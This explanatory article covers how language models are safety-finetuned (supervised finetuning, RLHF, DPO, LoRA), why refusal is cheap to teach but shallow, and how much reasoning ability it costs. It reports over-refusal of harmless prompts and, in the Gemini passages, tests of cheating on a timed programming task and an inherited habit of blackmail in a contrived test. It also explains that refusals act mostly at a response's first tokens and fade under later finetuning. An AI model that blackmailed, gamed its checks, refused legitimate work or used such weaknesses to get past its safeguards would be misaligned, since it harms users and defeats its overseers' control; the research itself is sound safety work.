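# Safety finetuning of language models, its cost to general ability, and why false information persists

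## How a language model is finetuned for safety

Safety finetuning trains a language model, after its main training, on examples or preferences meant to stop harmful outputs. It mostly teaches the model to refuse requests that the developer judges harmful. Researchers disagree about how much general ability the model loses in the process, a loss they call the safety tax. Safety finetuning has done much less to reduce information harm, which is harm caused by what a text says or reveals, such as a false answer to an honest question.

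A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Much of the text comes from the web. For example, OpenAI's 2026 summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra lists pages collected by its crawler GPTBot alongside data from third parties. The pretraining objective doesn't distinguish text that a developer would want the finished model to write from text that it wouldn't. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following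 a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a far smaller body of text that the developer has picked for the purpose.

Developers built refusal training for requests such as how to break into a neighbour's house without setting off the alarm. Other requests involve false medical claims. A patient might ask, in good faith, whether high-dose vitamin C can replace chemotherapy for her breast cancer, and another user might ask for a newspaper-style article claiming that the measles vaccine, which is safe, is dangerous.

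### Supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning trains the model to reproduce chosen responses to given prompts. A safety example is a harmful request paired with a refusal. The burglary request could be the prompt, and the response could be "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give as a typical refusal. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the chosen response, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

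$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss for one refusal is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each of its tokens, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.1. Pretraining uses the same calculation, but here it is applied only to the response. Developers rely on the model to generalise, so that after training on enough such pairs it also refuses harmful requests outside the dataset.

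### Preference training

A demonstration shows the model one good response, but not how much worse the alternatives are. People also often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one. Preference training therefore uses comparisons. The model produces several responses to a prompt, and a labeller marks which are better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. These rankings are noisy, since the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

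In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is to turn the comparisons into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other:

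$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w)+\exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a lead of 2 means that the better-rated response wins 88% of comparisons. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The reward model learns by lowering

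$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own weights. The loss is large wherever the reward model gives the labeller's choice the lower score. For the burglary request, $y_w$ would be a refusal and $y_l$ a set of instructions.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards:

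$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised finetuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd texts that the reward model scores highly because it was never trained on anything like them. It also keeps the model from repeating a handful of stock answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for maximising this objective.

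The objective has an exact solution on paper, which shows what preference training does to a model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal finetuned model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 150.

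Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They solved the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry model. Because only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both responses answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. With $g_\theta(y)=\log\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ for how much likelier, on a logarithmic scale, the model in training makes response $y$ than the reference model does, the remainder is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

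$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

DPO trains the model to make the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

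### LoRA

All of these losses leave open which weights may change. Full finetuning changes every one, and for a large model that takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and for such a matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

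$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. (This $r$ is a whole number and has nothing to do with the reward.) Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model starts out exactly as it was.

The number $r$ caps the rank of the correction, which is the number of independent directions in which it can shift the layer's output. At rank 1, $A$ reduces the input to a single number, and $B$ multiplies a fixed direction by that number. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 correction to it has only 24,576 trainable parameters. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training to about a third. After training, the developer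 can add $BA$ to $W$, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

### Scoring the result

Experimenters test a model's safety before and after finetuning by giving it harmful requests and measuring the share that it answers. In a typical experiment, described in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) finetuned reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, and used a second language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge whether each response was harmful. A model that gives harmful answers to 31 of the 310 requests scores 10%. Many papers instead report the share handled safely, so a higher score can mean a safer or a less safe model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's text defines their "safety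 score" as the harmful share, but their plots treat a higher score as safer.

Experimenters measure general utility, meaning how well the model does ordinary work, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers can be checked. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). They sampled eight answers to each question, took the fraction that were right, and averaged those fractions over the questions to get a score called Pass@1. If accuracy on a benchmark falls from 60% before safety finetuning to 55% after it, the safety tax on that benchmark is five percentage points.

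Both numbers depend on the choice of test. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, so their safety figures cover only requests made openly. The main safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that earlier models handled badly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that refused every question containing a medical or chemical word could do very well on harmful requests and lose little on mathematics and code, so developers have added a third measure, the number of harmless requests refused. OpenAI's card plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on the same balance, using four public tests and one of the firm's own that checks whether refusals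 hold under common adversarial techniques.

### From InstructGPT to written policies

In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI brought the three-step recipe of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning to general-purpose assistants with the InstructGPT family of models. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The supervised step used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. InstructGPT had no refusal training, although it is often described as the ancestor of safety finetuning. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labellers put helpfulness first during training, because doing otherwise required design decisions that the team left for later. They ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness only in the final evaluations.

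Anthropic addressed the omitted part within weeks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses. For the second, they tried to get the model to help with harmful tasks, such as a bank robbery, and marked the *more harmful* response, so the other response counted as better. The two aims conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on a mixture learned to favour help where it was appropriate and a polite refusal where it was not. Other researchers have since used the data. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), for example, used about 100,000 of the comparisons in *More RLHF, More Trust?* to train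 small open models with both PPO and DPO.

Provoking and grading harmful text is slow and unpleasant work, and Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that they might find it upsetting. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human feedback for helpfulness but used an AI system to judge harm. The only human guidance on harm was a written text that the system used for grading. Such texts have since become central. Anthropic now has a Constitution for its Claude models, and its 2026 document on Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a rule in that Constitution that the model must follow certain hard constraints even when it views them as unethical.

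Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 for safety in 2025. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a written specification of what a response may contain. For the supervised step, the developers attach the specification to the prompt and have a reasoning model consult it and answer. A second model judges the answers and discards unsafe ones. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and finetune on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to reason from the specification without seeing it. The training examples include full answers, refusals that offer alternatives, and answers that give general guidance but leave out operational detail.

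In the reinforcement learning step, the reward for a response is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ is a score for compliance with the specification, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer to the burglary request gets $s=0$, so its reward is 0 even if $h$ is high. A curt refusal is safe but has a low $h$. A refusal that includes a reason and offers legitimate help, such as advice on securing one's own home, can get a higher reward than either.

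OpenAI changed its safety training because plain refusal training had made its models overly sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier model, the same question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound in two phrasings. It fully answered the one phrased as a technical engineering question and refused the one that suggested a plan to cause harm. They then compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with the newer method gave safer responses when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe ones when it was plainly malicious. A reasoning model graded the responses against OpenAI's content policies, so the results measure agreement with those policies.

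The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, describes the same combination. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, and this reasoning allows it to follow OpenAI's written policies. To counter misuse in cybersecurity, OpenAI supplements finetuning with classifiers that run alongside the model, and it also looks for abuse offline.

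## Why refusal is cheap to teach

A few hundred examples and a short training run can sharply reduce how often a model helps with harmful requests. Teaching refusal therefore takes little data and computing time, but producing the examples takes more human labour than one would guess from their number.

### How little training it takes

An early sign that such training needs little data came from GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, finetuned it to answer sensitive questions in line with written positions, such as opposing violence and treating beauty as subjective. Their training set had 80 questions, each with an answer of 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and science, and ten addressed areas where the model had done badly. OpenAI's *Improving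 language model behavior* gives the set's size as about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3. The model went through the set twice in batches of four, for a total of 40 weight updates.

Human raters then scored answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the positions, without knowing which model had written each one. The finetuned models scored higher on average than the originals, and the gain grew with model size. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison finetuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The control models' text was less toxic than the originals' but more toxic than that of the models trained on the 80 answers. The largest finetuned model's accuracy was within 1% of the original's on 12 of 18 tests of general ability and within 3% on all of them, though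 it was more often slightly lower than higher.

PALMS taught positions, and most of its answers were not refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested refusals more directly and varied the number of safety examples. They finetuned three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with responses, mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. When the researchers read the first 50 responses to malicious instructions from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without safety examples, they judged 44 unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 500, the model still averaged 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4.

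The training fitted on two workstation GPUs. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 and went through the data four times in batches of 128, so even the largest mixture needed fewer than 700 updates, and most of that work went on the ordinary instructions. General scores for the LLaMA model hardly moved:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | OpenBookQA (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | AlpacaEval (preferred to a reference model) |
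|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The AlpacaEval differences are within the noise, since the team used only 300 of its instructions. None of these tests involves long reasoning or programming, so they could miss a loss in either.

Adding more examples also had a drawback. At 2,000, the LLaMA model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such look-alikes. The phrasing of the training examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to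 breaking into a house") than models trained on the instructions themselves. A few hundred examples therefore teach a model a general tendency to refuse, but it needs more varied data to learn which requests to refuse.

Later experiments have gone lower on each count, with ten examples, a rank-1 correction and ten minutes of training.

### Supervised finetuning alone in Gemini

Those early models were far weaker than today's, and developers now usually add reinforcement learning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had posted by mid-June 2026, provides evidence on whether the extra stage matters for safety. (SFT is supervised finetuning.) The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, finetuned them on Gemini's usual supervised data, and compared them with the production versions,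 which had also gone through the later stages.

The supervised-only and production models scored much the same in all the tests. These covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, choices in short dilemmas, and signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. They also covered cheating on a programming task, in which the model had to speed up an algorithm without tampering with the script that timed it. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, and used other models to check the responses for bad behaviour.

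This suggests that a developer could teach most refusal behavior by imitation alone, without a reward model, though it doesn't show how many examples that would take. Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. Many of the hits in the user prompts were probably false positives.

Readers of the post raised two further problems. First, the comparison has no model with pretraining alone, so it cannot show how much pretraining and supervised finetuning each contributed. This matters because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way pretraining text discusses AI affects how well aligned the resulting model is, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. Second, Google's safety reinforcement learning might be weak, in which case the similar scores would reflect Google's methods in particular.

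*Value Drifts* (2025) independently supports a milder version of the claim. In its experiments, supervised finetuning largely fixed the values that a model expressed. Preference training on widely used datasets changed them little, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets expressed similar values. When the researchers built comparisons with a wider gap in values, preference training could override the effect of supervised finetuning. Later training stages can therefore change a model's behaviour, but only if their data favour different behaviour.

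### Recognition, refusal and the link between them

Teaching a model to refuse does little damage to its general ability, and the usual explanation is that the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Pretraining data contains a great deal about crime and harm, so the model can distinguish a request for burglary instructions from a request for a cake recipe. The data also contains many refusals, so the model can write one. Finetuning only has to make the model likely to refuse harmful requests.

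Bianchi and colleagues have some evidence for the first part. They turned hateful or prejudiced instructions into questions about the model's opinion, beginning "Do you think that". The model trained without safety examples gave safe answers to these questions, often rejecting the premise, so it could evidently recognize that the claims were objectionable. It still wrote the harmful text when told to. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of OpenAI's models wrote the responses to the ordinary instructions in its training. The safe opinions may therefore come partly from that model's training as well as from pretraining.

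*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for recognition of harm in a model's internal state. It inserts the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at different points in a response and examines the model's state at those tokens. A simple linear classifier could use these states to separate harmful from harmless cases, and the separation was clearer later in the response. Models learn the markers in finetuning, as part of the chat format, so the result shows that finetuned models have this information but not that they had it after pretraining.

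There is more direct evidence that pretrained models can already refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before any safety finetuning. The models produced harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time, respectively. When the researchers began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In written English, text that begins with a refusal normally continues as one. The experiment shows that a model has little left to learn once the decision to refuse has been made. It does not test whether the model can recognize a harmful request, because the researchers made that decision for it.

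The remaining gap is easy to write down. Let $o$ stand for a refusal opening and $x$ for a harmful request. Then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)+\big[1-P(o\mid x)\big]\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\text{not } o)$$

For the pretrained Llama-2-7B, $P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$ is about 2%. The safety-trained chat version opens 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If training only made the pretrained model open with a refusal that often, and its other responses stayed as harmful as before, the overall rate of harmful responses would drop from about 69% to about 5%. The chat version's actual rate was 0%, so by this rough estimate the opening alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

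The finetuning loss also favours this shortcut, since unlikely tokens add far more to the loss than likely ones. The first token of a refusal can be unlikely at the start of finetuning, but the words that follow it are already likely, so there is little to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that when a model reliably continues as it began, the training signal at late positions is small whatever the loss, and most of the learning happens at the first few tokens.

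### How deep the change goes

Qi and colleagues measured the pattern in finished models. They took harmful instructions paired with harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's predictions and the pretrained model's at each token of the answer. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so if a response gets past its opening without refusing, the safety-trained model continues much as the pretrained one would.

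They trace this to the training data. People who write demonstrations naturally put the refusal at the start, not partway through a harmful answer such as a burglary guide. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on responses it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one.

Changing the training data helps, as expected if the data cause the problem. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response starts badly and then turns into a refusal, and the effect of training reached further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with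 the staged version. On a natural-log scale, the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so it had some effect well past the opening, while the staged version made it about 8,000 times less likely.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. The trained model's divergence from the original stays high throughout the response on safety prompts but low on general prompts. The low divergence is encouraging for general ability, but models with similar predictions can still differ in accuracy, so benchmarks are needed to check it.

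Shallow training has not disappeared. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as a known condition of current models and makes use of it. Its model writes a short assessment of the conversation, then a decision on whether to answer, and training has most of its effect around that decision. This keeps the change small, but safety no longer depends on a stock phrase. Qi and colleagues measured 7-billion-parameter models that answered directly, so their results are a poor guide to systems such as GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason from written policies before answering.

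### What the low figure leaves out

The low figure covers only the last step, for someone who already has a capable pretrained model, a list of harmful requests and a supply of good responses, as Bianchi and colleagues did. They drew their 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which hired workers had created by trying to provoke harmful responses and scoring the results. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had already trained for safety, wrote new responses, and the researchers checked them by hand. They could not reuse the original responses because they found that these often contained no refusal. They also found that a model trained partly on a similar Anthropic dataset sometimes responded to a malicious instruction by claiming not to understand it.

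Somebody also has to decide what the model should refuse. For PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote a position on each, with reasons that drew on American law and international human rights standards. Their health position, for example, opposed unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment, which would cover the question about vitamin C and chemotherapy. They also wrote the prompts and the guidelines for the answers, and hired a professional writer. The dataset had only 80 answers, but testing took a lot of work, because each model answered 40 test questions three times and three people rated every answer, for a total of 360 ratings per model. After an earlier evaluation, Solaiman and Dennison had also added examples where the model was weak. They called prompt writing "extremely resource-intensive", and *The Ghost in the Machine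 has an American accent* (2022), a critique of the values in GPT-3, also says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money.

These costs are partly one-off, because Bianchi and colleagues released their data and other teams can train on it for little more than the price of computing time. But a cheap training run may also pass on the results of an expensive one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this in a follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), by finetuning the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from an open model, Olmo 3, and varying only which model had written the answers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's originals, the trained model picked up two of Gemini's odd habits: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

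The team concludes that once a teacher model has a behaviour, for instance from reinforcement learning, passing it on is easier. It did not test whether models inherit refusals this way, but if they do, Gemini's supervised stage may look effective partly because an earlier model went through the more demanding training. Unwanted habits were harder to remove than to pass on. Dropping the few prompts most closely tied to a habit had almost no effect on it, but replacing the answers to those prompts got rid of it.

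A small change is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues note that later finetuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless.

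## How much general ability safety finetuning costs

In published experiments, the general ability a model loses through safety finetuning ranges from none to more than half of its reasoning score. Much of that variation comes from the training method. Two runs that make a model about equally safe can leave its general ability scores 30 points apart.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the safety tax a formal definition. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the weights before safety finetuning, $\theta$ for the weights after it, and $J_r$ for the model's average score on a chosen set of reasoning tasks. Then

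$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta)-J_r(\theta_0),\qquad T_r=\max(0,\,-\Delta_r)$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the change in the score and $T_r$ is the tax, which is zero if the score rises. The result holds only for the chosen tasks, so the same training can cost ten points in mathematics and nothing in programming. The definition also needs a "before" model that differs from the finished one only in its safety finetuning. Experimenters who download a reasoning model and finetune it themselves have one. A developer who mixes safety examples into general training doesn't.

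### The older alignment tax

Concern about this cost predates reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They removed most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, so that the updates also kept ordinary text likely.

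Bai and colleagues found that their small models got worse at standard tests after preference training, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well as before or better. Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced the loss by averaging the weights from before and after preference training. All of these results concern preference training as a whole, much of it aimed at helpfulness, so they provide little evidence about how much training a model to refuse reduces its general ability.

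### Refusal training on reasoning models

Training a model to reason tends to weaken its refusals, which has made the cost of safety finetuning a pressing question again. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model, with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team made from it by finetuning on worked solutions. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions, and the reasoning model to 60.4%.

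Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a smaller effect of this kind without changing the model's weights. Users of the Qwen3 models can switch thinking on or off. At four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. A developer of a reasoning model therefore has a reason to leave safety finetuning until last.

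Huang and colleagues tested how much general ability a model loses in that last step. They finetuned all the weights of s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from each of two datasets, separately, going through the data five times. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before declining it. On eight H200 GPUs, training took 0.167 hours (ten minutes) with the short refusals and 0.245 hours with the reasoned ones.

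| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (chat model) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70% |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning model) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 13% means 4 right answers instead of 12. MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, gives firmer evidence, with right answers falling from 458 to 244. After ten minutes of training on short refusals, the model did worse on all three tests than the chat model it came from. Training on reasoned refusals lowered scores far less, by about 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

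Huang and colleagues concluded that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety. Their results for two other reasoning models built on the same chat model don't fit that conclusion well. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA without the gain in safety that a trade-off implies. Its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. When trained on DirectRefusal instead, it lost about 15 points and its share of harmful answers fell to 1.2%.

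The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek's R1. Finetuning on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 55.56 to 54.55, a loss of two questions out of 198. The safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

*SafeChain* (2025) presents its dataset as a way to make reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning, based on tests with DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say that their findings contradict this claim, but the two studies nearly agree on the DeepSeek model. The clear losses came on s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, and Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 harmful requests from a dataset of about 40,000 examples. The long reasoning in SafeChain also came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what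 the model would have written itself.

### Training text unlike the model's own

Based on this suspicion, Xie and colleagues developed a method called distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). They ask the target model to rewrite each reasoning passage and each refusal in a safety dataset in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, they use the original text instead. They then finetune the model on the rewritten dataset with the same settings as before.

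They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as Huang and colleagues' main model, with three datasets. The reasoning average covers GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines). The safety average is the share of safe responses to three sets of harmful prompts, including some jailbreaks.

| Finetuning data for s1.1-7B | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
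|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 (reasoning from a policy) | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT (a structured check for harm) | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT, and only a fifth with STAR-1. On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average (with AIME in place of MMLU-Pro) from 68.4 to 47.0, while the rewritten version lowered it only to 60.1. Rewriting also reduced safety somewhat. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses was 91.6% with the original text and 82.0% with the rewritten text.

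Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of original text. Accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% as they added more. In a second experiment, they held the total at 600 examples and increased the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. In both experiments, accuracy rose and fell with the similarity between the finetuned and original models' responses to mathematics problems. They conclude that the shift in the model's output distribution is a main cause of the loss.

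The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because a model that has stopped solving a problem will write something unlike the original solution and also get the answer wrong, whatever the cause. Besides matching the model's own style, rewriting makes the text longer and more varied, since DirectRefusal has only one fixed sentence of thinking and a thousand rewrites of it will differ. Having a different model do the rewriting could separate these effects. If the result were just as good, variety would be a better explanation than style.

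In the same study, ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety average from 38.3 to 89.3, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2, about as high as the full thousand did. Most of the gain in safety comes from the first few examples, but reasoning keeps getting worse as more are added. A developer could therefore limit the damage by using only a few examples, though such a small dataset gives the model little help in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

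### Changes to more weights than refusal needs

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attributed the loss of general ability to full finetuning. If safe behaviour depends on only a few directions inside the model, a small correction should be enough to teach it. But when they compared the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after full safety finetuning, they found changes spread over far more directions. The stable rank of the change, a measure of how many directions carry much of it, was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. They suspected that most of the change was unnecessary and interfered with reasoning.

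Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal with rank-1 LoRA. The models became about as safe as with full finetuning, and their accuracy stayed close to that of the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on AIME, while the smallest model improved. They evaluated the models after every pass through the data, so LoRA's advantage does not depend on choosing a favorable stopping point.

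In further tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, raising the correction's rank above 1 did not improve the balance of safety and reasoning. Correcting only the up-projection, the matrix that expands the input to each layer's feed-forward block, worked at least as well as correcting the whole block. Correcting only 16 middle layers of the model's 48 was nearly sufficient, while correcting only early or late layers worked noticeably worse.

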